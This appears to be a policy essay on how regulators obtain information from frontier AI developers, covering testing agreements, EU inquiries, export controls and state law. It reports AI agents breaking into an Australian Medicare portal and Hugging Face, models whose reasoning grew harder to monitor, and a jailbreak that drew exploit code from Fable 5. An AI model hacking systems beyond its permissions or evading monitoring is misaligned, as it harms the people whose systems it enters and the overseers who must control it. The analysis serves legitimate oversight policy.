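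Many plausible rules violate this condition. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 10% for each of two groups of users. One model has an error rate of 4% for the first group and 14% for the second, and another model has the reverse. Both models fail, but a provider that sends each query to one of them at random has an error rate of 9% for both groups and passes without improving either model. The regulator can prevent this by tightening the rule, but the tighter rule would also exclude some providers whose single model complied with the original.

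### Models that never leave the company

All of this assumes that the regulator knows the model exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what happens when a developer uses a finished model only within the company. Outside users, researchers and journalists may notice problems with a publicly released model even if the developer tells them nothing, but they have no access to an internal one.

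Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity before demanding information about it. But to show that a law covers an internal model, the regulator may need to know how much computing power went into training the model, what the model can do or how the company uses it. The regulator often has no right to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

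The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would also bar developers that refuse from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without officials finding out, unless an employee told them or the company released it.

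Existing laws solve parts of the problem. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register and renew every two years, so the state knows who they are but not which models they run internally. California's SB 53 has no register. Both laws require developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying data, and neither defines "extensive" internal use. Kwon and Casper find that in the EU, a developer must give regulators a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

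Regulators need to know something about a developer before they can ask it for information. This is probably less of an obstacle with the leading developers than with little-known companies, because the industry is so concentrated that officials already know whom to ask. But they don't know what to ask about, and a vague question to OpenAI or Anthropic may bring a vague but accurate answer.

### Testing by agreement

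The US testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute get their information mainly by asking for it. According to NIST, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. They allow work in classified settings and let specialists from other parts of the government take part. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with the British institute.

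These descriptions mention capabilities, risks and safeguards, but not what a safeguard costs the developer. The numerical example suggests a reason, since a low-cost developer would lose its whole rent of 5 if a test revealed its costs, and so would not volunteer for one. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon threatens the developer less and may be useful to it, because government specialists have classified knowledge that the developer lacks. A regulator can therefore learn a great deal about a model's danger from voluntary agreements and still not know how much the developer could concede.

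A developer can refuse access to each new model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left the British institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The British government said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. Agreements with several developers thus gave Britain some protection, but only briefly. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not receive either company's next models.

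The developer's home government can also refuse access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the British until American officials had tested them. The White House reversed the request in October after British lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The institute was then testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

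### The Commission's questions

The European Commission can compel developers to answer its questions, and its first months of doing so show how much what it learns depends on what it asks. On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' hacking incidents before the incidents became public (ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies by mid-September.

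In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico reports that the Commission had consulted its panel of scientific experts and that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk adds that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

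More than three months after the first private briefings, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Virkkunen told ECO that it had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Baron and Myerson's model addresses a different problem, because it assumes that the company always knows its own costs. Even a well-drafted request for information cannot get a developer to disclose what it hasn't found out.

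The Commission can check developers' answers by asking several of them the same question. If one company reports twenty escapes and another with similar models and tests reports none, the second company's models may be safer, or it may not have looked for escapes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see internal models and ask follow-up questions the same day. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators from outside organisations. Martino Lena notes that he did so only days after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. She accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that a regulator shouldn't have to rely on a company's good faith.

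Hungary's proposal goes further by creating a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a model they consider dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, said in December that voluntary pledges were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). An earlier Hungarian paper called for security-cleared evaluators vetted in advance by the authorities, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

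The company's pledge and the Hungarian plan would both reduce the information rent, but they differ in who controls the evaluators. A company that invites evaluators can generally choose them, decide what they see and end the arrangement. A public team with the power to stop a model would answer to the EU. Kwon and Casper cite a precedent in American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. But those inspectors work in their own country, whereas an EU team could hardly work in a Californian office without the company's consent, and probably the US government's too.

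Evaluators also need a standard to judge by. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. More outside experts could confirm the loss of monitorability, but only OpenAI has decided how much of it is acceptable.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

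On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI and the government found no sign that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises documents, tabled in parliament by a minister in November, that show how the news passed from one office to the next.

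| Date | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody, although OpenAI has the records |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI, as nobody reads the email that day |
| 11 September | Staff find the email about 36 hours later | The agency's cybersecurity team |
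| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline | Senior managers and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's office tells colleagues across the government | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
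| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently had not noticed it. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before telling Australia, and word took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office through the Australian government. Only the 29-day delay fits the usual picture of a developer withholding what it knows from a regulator.

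OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned to report even partial information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and written to technical staff, Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI was monitoring training in real time and had reported a newer hack to New South Wales within 48 hours.

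Legal deadlines might have shortened the 29 days. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's gives them 72 hours. If those periods had started on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August under California's deadline and by 15 August under New York's. But both deadlines apply only to critical incidents, and a breach that Australian officials rated as low in impact might not have qualified. Only a duty to monitor agents, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened the first 54 days.

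Australian officials also had information to protect. The agency's head of information security planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach unless both sides agreed, and ministerial staff worried that the company would announce it first. Such an agreement would have suited both sides, but it would have delayed news of the danger to other governments whose websites OpenAI's agents might have entered. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

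### Staff, pay and computing power

Regulators also need enough people and computers to make sense of what they receive. OpenAI said in October that its review of past incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day. Its models were running on around 7,000 graphics processors to search about 50 petabytes of data. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for about 20 days of that work, and the British institute's larger budget would pay for about 160.

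Britain is closer to the developers in computing power than in budget. The institute has priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips, but it shares the machine with other researchers, and OpenAI assigned more chips than that to one review. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers report. Finland and Estonia asked EU leaders for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, so they evidently don't think the EU has enough yet.

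Regulators also have difficulty matching developers' pay. In 2025 the British institute advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, a very high salary for a civil servant. Anthropic advertised research engineer jobs starting at around $300,000, before any shares. The EU's AI Office hires much of its technical staff on ordinary EU contracts that pay less than the British posts. Public institutes can still attract people who want to work in the public interest, but developers can hire them away once they have experience with unreleased models.

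A regulator can learn something useful with fewer resources than a developer, because it can check a few important claims while the developer has to review everything its agents have done. But the regulator needs enough specialists to know which claims are doubtful.

### Dependence, and what compulsory disclosure could change

A regulator that relies on a developer for access to its models may come to depend on the developer's goodwill. Suppose an institute expects to test three more models and values access to each at 2. It has found a serious flaw in the current model. Publishing the finding would be worth 2 to the public, but there is an even chance that the developer would respond by ending the institute's access. The expected loss of 3 is greater than the benefit of 2, so the institute stays quiet. If a law guaranteed its access, it would publish.

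After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on the incident. According to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files and on $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The credits were worth less than OpenAI spent in a day on its own review. Frazier said the report left basic questions open, including how deeply the hack reached into OpenAI's systems.

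The evidence that public institutes stay silent to keep their access is weaker. The British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 after it published its findings on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. The White House's request explains the refusal better than retaliation does, since Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access. Public testers can also become dependent on their own government. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the American testing centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence.

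Compulsory disclosure would reduce this dependence and could reduce the information rent by making developers prove their claims. In the numerical example, suppose the regulator demands 10 units of strictness from every developer unless it documents that its costs are high, and preparing the documents costs 1. A high-cost developer would then accept at most 4.5 units. The regulator gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7 units on average, instead of 5.

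A low-cost developer would be tempted to submit false documents, because it would keep 4.5 after paying 1 for them and 4.5 for the lighter terms. If the regulator tests a quarter of these claims and imposes a fine of 20 for a false one, the expected fine is 5, so lying no longer pays. Since only high-cost developers then submit claims, the tests cost the regulator 0.25 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.45 on average, leaving it with 6.25. A regulator acting alone could not justify testing every developer at a cost of 3 each, but it could afford occasional tests backed by a large fine.

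This works only if the regulator can run the test and will keep checking even after years without finding a lie. The Commission's fines may be large enough, but its ability to check is doubtful. Uuk reports that campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November, complaining that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and calling for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

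Kwon and Casper suggest that developers give regulators the data behind their risk assessments in confidence, as banks and drug companies do. They also suggest that the law cover an internal model once the total computing power used to run it passes a threshold. Computing power is easier to verify than a company's description of its research, but it may not track the danger closely. They call whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only reliable source on models that never leave the company. They say California's law protects employees who report such risks, but New York's does not.

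## The home government's veto over access to restricted models

A law that requires a foreign developer to disclose what it knows can fail if the developer's home government forbids the disclosure. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that government is the United States, which has jurisdiction over their headquarters, staff and model exports. In the summer of 2026, European and British officials who wanted access to Anthropic's newest models had to ask both the company and the US government.

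### The EU's talks over Mythos

When Anthropic released Mythos in early April, its partners included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan. The Financial Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only foreign public body known to have the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newspaper that month that he wanted the governments of America's allies to use the technology too.

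By May, OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, but Anthropic had still made no offer after four or five meetings with it. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question, The Decoder reports. The talks may therefore have stalled partly because the Commission had not yet clearly asked for access. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

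Citing unnamed people, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that Commission officials were about to visit San Francisco to ask for the model. It added that any final decision on EU access would probably require approval. If this meant Washington's approval, Anthropic could not decide alone even before the government restricted its models in June. *Anthropic to give EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos* (Volpicelli, 2026), also citing unnamed people, reported that Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, after "weeks of fruitless engagement". ENISA's spokesperson confirmed the offer on the record but said the two sides were still working out the conditions.

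Unnamed sources described those conditions differently. Some told the Financial Times that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems. If ENISA searches European networks for flaws with a model that runs on Anthropic's computers, the company may learn about the flaws too. A source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* instead emphasised secure access on the European side, which would keep the model out of the wrong hands. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU had to set up a secure mechanism before ENISA could start, so Europe's preparations probably caused some of the delay.

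ENISA and Anthropic were due to meet on 18 June, but on 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using the company's newest models. Brussels then held talks with the White House. Britain's prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The same article describes ENISA as having lost access it already had, which is probably wrong, because the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to effective access, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports.

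On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though not the newer Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence. About 100 days had passed since the offer. The American export controls were in force for only 18 of those days, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations after the controls ended. The delay therefore had at least three possible causes: the dispute over terms, Europe's security preparations and the US government's continuing influence. Nobody involved has said publicly how much each contributed.

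### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get US permission before letting any foreign national use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

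CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, since an internet connection may indicate a user's location but not their nationality. Anthropic therefore turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

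The government said it was concerned about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had found one for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence. It argued that the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

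Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account, reporting that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If this account is accurate, turning off Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

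These are the company's own tests, though, and the government has published no comparable analysis. Officials also had to decide before they knew whether the technique could unlock more of the model's abilities. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, which would unblock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. That uncertainty made a short pause to check defensible, but it does not explain why officials told the company so little about the problem it was supposed to fix.

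On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

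The company made four pledges as well.

- Government testers will get expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. They will also get the safeguards to test and help from Anthropic's staff.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
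- It will help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the bargain in similar terms. In a letter seen by Bloomberg, he wrote that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a promise to report malicious activity. It is hard to tell how much the order itself achieved, because Anthropic says some of the pledges reflect work it was already doing. The pledges also came with no deadlines and no penalties for breaking them.

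Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. It was losing business every day, and it had announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, possibly as soon as October. The government was under less pressure, although American companies had lost the models too. In Rubinstein's terms, the company was the less patient party. Its pledges also required mainly staff time and computing power, probably worth much less than the business it would have lost by keeping its newest models offline.

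### Legal doubts about the order

Ghaffary and Eastland report that the order raised legal questions about using export controls to regulate access to AI models. These controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information leave the country or reach a foreign national inside it. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers, but the model stays on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had previously advised that letting foreign customers run software on American servers was not in itself an export of the software. Members of Congress had proposed a Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests they doubted whether existing law covered it.

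Officials could reply that an answer explaining how to attack a computer system is technical information, and that sending it to a foreigner is an export. This argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, whose safeguards block most such answers. But it is a poor justification for banning every use of the models, including translation and ordinary programming.

Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the order after 18 days, so the question remains open. The export-control statute also exempts most actions taken under it from the usual court review of agency decisions. A developer that thinks an order is unlawful therefore has few quick ways to challenge it and will usually do better to negotiate.

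### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a public order. On 26 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would first offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the administration, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI said it was complying but that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

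The president's order of 2 June had disclaimed any power to require licences for models, but a request can still be hard to refuse when a rival's newest models are offline. Suppose a developer would lose 2 units of value from a limited release and 10 from a forced shutdown. It will comply if it thinks refusing carries more than a one in five chance of a shutdown. By acting once against Anthropic, the government may have made voluntary requests to other developers more effective, and it did not have to defend the legality of a second order.

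### What a veto does to a negotiation

Suppose a foreign regulator and a developer would together gain 10 units from access to a restricted model. An even split gives each 5. If the home government has to consent, it can ask for something in return, such as a promise about security or a concession on trade. An even split among the three then gives each about 3.3.

The home government may also expect to lose from the deal, because the model could leak or the government's own agencies could lose a head start. The other two parties would have to make up for this loss before the three could share any gain.

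| Home government's position | Surplus to share | Foreign regulator's gain | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Veto, and no loss from the deal | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Veto, and a loss of 4 from the deal | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Veto, and a loss of 12 from the deal | None | 0 | 0 |

In the last case the veto prevents a deal that would have made the three parties worse off overall, since the other two would have gained a combined 10 while the home government lost 12. But the home government may also block a deal that would benefit everyone, because it hopes to get more by waiting or overestimates its own loss.

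A possible veto weakens the developer's promises even before the home government uses it. Suppose access to a model is worth 8 to ENISA, which must first spend 3 on a secure facility for testing it. If the developer can guarantee access, ENISA gains 5. If Washington is only 50% likely to allow access, the expected gain falls to 1. If the chance is below 37.5%, ENISA would do better not to build the facility. It could reduce the risk by building one that also works for other companies' models. The Commission is planning a similar secure testing platform, which Techzine says should be ready by the end of 2026.

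The EU's power to demand access doesn't remove the home government's veto. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to hand over a model and Washington forbade it, the company would have to break either EU or American law. The Commission can impose large fines, but individuals who deliberately violate American export law can go to prison. Washington can also stop the company from operating in the United States, where most of its staff and computers are. Anthropic would therefore almost certainly obey Washington, and the Commission would gain little by fining it for withholding access it could not legally give.

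The foreign regulator can negotiate with the home government directly, as Brussels and London did. But the home government may want help in return on defence or trade, and ENISA and the AI Office don't control those policies.

### When a veto becomes an excuse

A developer may also benefit from the veto, because it can blame its home government for refusing terms that it didn't want to offer itself. Suppose that a regulator asks for tests worth 5, and the developer replies that its government will allow only tests worth 2. If the regulator insists on 5, it will get nothing if the reply is true and 5 if it is false, so it should insist only if it thinks the chance that the reply is true is below 60%. Above that, it will settle for 2, and a developer that lied will keep the difference as an information rent.

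The June order made such explanations more believable, because Washington had now cut off foreign users. The order came too late to explain why Anthropic made no offer in April or most of May, though informal American objections might. OpenAI, which had the same home government, offered the Commission a cyber model in May, which suggests that Anthropic's own choices mattered. The comparison is not conclusive, because Washington may have considered Mythos more dangerous than GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Anthropic may have had fewer engineers to spare.

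The home government's role is clearer in the September case, when Britain lost access, because the White House later reversed its own request. A regulator told by a developer that its home government had blocked access could ask that government to confirm this in writing. A refusal to answer would not prove that the developer's claim was false, but a clear denial would make it much harder for the developer to use the same excuse again.

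### The government as a customer

The US government also buys AI, and in its dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the company's model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

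Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to summarise what happened next. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, an official ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

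Losing the contract alone would have cost little to a company that investors later valued at $965 billion. The designation also restricted what other companies could use when they worked for the Pentagon. This is the kind of threat that Nash added to his theory in 1953. It did not persuade Anthropic to give up its two prohibitions, but other developers that sell to the Pentagon now know that a refusal can lead to the same designation.

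Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have reached different conclusions about them. On 27 August a federal court in California threw out one designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

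On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second law, used here, covers "any person". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations, and it treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless error. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

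Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant a rehearing because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Contractors still have to follow the second designation in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

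If the appeals court's reading stands, a government can treat a developer's limits on the use of its model as a security risk. Those limits are deployment terms, and foreign regulators may want developers to keep them. A home government with a lot of leverage can therefore loosen a model's restrictions as well as tighten them, depending on which department is negotiating.

### Trade pressure on foreign rules

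The American government can also pressure foreign regulators directly by retaliating against their rules in other areas. Canada's digital services tax is a well-documented case, although it did not concern AI. The tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users above a threshold, and much of it fell on American companies. The first payments, which covered several years, were due on 30 June 2025.

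On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax and threatened new tariffs. Canada announced on 29 June that it would repeal the tax, but it got little more than renewed talks in return. Those talks produced no agreement by the target date of 21 July, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

An AI regulator could face the same choice. Suppose a testing requirement is worth 6 to a country, and American tariffs in response would cost it 20. The country should drop the requirement if it thinks tariffs are more than 30% likely. The safety agency might still want to keep it, because exporters would bear the cost. In a bloc such as the EU, the costs may also fall mainly on a few member states, which then have a reason to press the others to drop the requirement.

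A large bloc like the EU can resist for longer because it can threaten tariffs of its own. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act despite American objections. Later that month the US State Department denied entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had accused OpenAI of blackmail. The EU did not withdraw the fine, but its officials learned that enforcing digital rules against an American company could affect them personally.

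### Is a single authority stronger?

The June order seems to support the view that regulators do better when one authority can act alone. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release and obtained a new safeguard within three weeks. The Commission needed about five months to get ENISA access to a model. Other countries also benefited from the American order because Anthropic put its new classifier into the version of Fable 5 it offers worldwide.

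But a single authority that acts unpredictably may give developers less reason to be careful. Suppose that an extra safeguard costs a developer 3 and a shutdown would cost it 20. If the safeguard cuts the chance of a shutdown from 50% to zero, it reduces the developer's expected loss by 10, so it is worth adding. If officials might still order a shutdown over a minor finding, the safeguard might cut the chance only to 40%. It then reduces the expected loss by only 2, and the developer will leave it out. The threat of a shutdown is still large in the second case, but most of it remains however careful the developer is.

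Anthropic says the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The government restricted the model anyway, so other developers could conclude that cooperating with testers offers little protection. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. Clear rules would suit the company, but its rivals would also learn from them which safeguards they needed.

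American government departments also wanted different things from Anthropic. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products because the company restricted their use, while the Commerce Department was demanding stronger restrictions on who could use them. NDTV Profit reports that when the Commerce Department eased the order on 26 June, it approved Mythos 5 for some government agencies as well as companies. A developer that satisfies one department may still be in conflict with another.

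Acting alone also shifts burdens to governments that had no part in the decision. Britain and the EU lost access to Fable 5 without a chance to argue for a narrower order. The Next Web reports that French leaders responded by calling for faster support for Mistral. If Mistral or another foreign developer comes close to the American models, foreign users will lose less the next time Washington cuts them off, and Washington will gain less by threatening to do so.

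## US states, the threat of fifty rulebooks and federal preemption

American states cannot block exports or negotiate with foreign governments, and most of their markets are too small to give them much leverage over a frontier developer. But a developer that sells a model across the country has to follow every state's law. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each passed a safety law for frontier developers. The White House and much of the industry wanted Congress to preempt such laws, meaning to override them with federal law.

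### Why weak states can have leverage together

Suppose that one state's safety law would cost a developer 2 a year, while a strict national law would cost 12. Five different state laws would cost the developer 10, so it would still have no reason to want the national law. But if it expects ten states to pass ten different laws, at a total cost of 20, it would do better to ask Congress for the national law, provided that this replaced the state laws. Without coordinating, the states would get a result that none could have bargained for alone. As with the shared launch cost, separate regulators can end up with more than a joint regulator would.

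The pressure on developers depends on state laws differing from one another. If nine states copy the first, each copy may add only 0.2 for extra paperwork, so all ten laws together cost the developer 3.8. The developer can accept that and will keep resisting the national law. Copying makes a bill easier to write and defend, but it weakens the threat that might get developers to negotiate in Washington.

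A developer can also fight the bills one at a time. If defeating each bill costs 0.5 in lobbying, defeating all ten costs 5, less than half the cost of the national law. Many state legislators work part-time and have few staff, so a company's lobbyists may understand a bill better than the people voting on it.

States may also fear losing investment, since they compete for the data centres that need their permits. A state that values a safety law at 1 will drop it if it sees a one in ten chance of losing a project worth 15. This fear is probably exaggerated, because a frontier safety law applies to the models a developer offers in the state, wherever it builds its data centres. The developer would be moving the project only to punish the state, and would have to pay for the move.

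### The tobacco settlement

Cigarette makers gave in to this kind of pressure in the 1990s. Mississippi sued them in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and about forty other states followed. Each trial could end in an enormous verdict and make more of the companies' internal documents public. In June 1997 the companies agreed with a group of state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation in return for protection from class actions. Only Congress could grant that protection, and the Senate abandoned the necessary bill a year later.

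Four states settled separately in the meantime, shortly before or during their trials. The remaining 46 then reached a joint agreement with the four largest companies, without needing Congress.

| States | Date | Approximate payments over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | July 1997 | $3.4 billion |
| Florida | August 1997 | $11.3 billion |
| Texas | January 1998 | $15.3 billion |
| Minnesota | May 1998 | $6.1 billion |
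| The other 46 | November 1998 | $206 billion |

The first four states received about $36 billion, or roughly $900 per resident, even before most-favoured-party clauses raised some of their payments. The other 46 obtained about the same per resident, so the sums don't show that states got more money by acting together. The joint settlement did bring the same limits on cigarette advertising to 46 states at once, and most of them never had to go to trial. They also benefited from the earlier cases, which had shown that the companies would pay.

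State AI laws put much less pressure on companies than the tobacco lawsuits did. A cigarette maker that had settled with 45 states could still lose billions to the 46th, so it had a strong reason to include every state. When one more state copies an AI safety law, a frontier developer has to complete another set of forms and risks a fine of perhaps a few million dollars if it breaks the law. The tobacco states were also suing over harm that had already happened. Attorneys general could reach a joint settlement with AI developers too, but they would first need claims large enough to worry the developers.

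### How far the state laws copy each other

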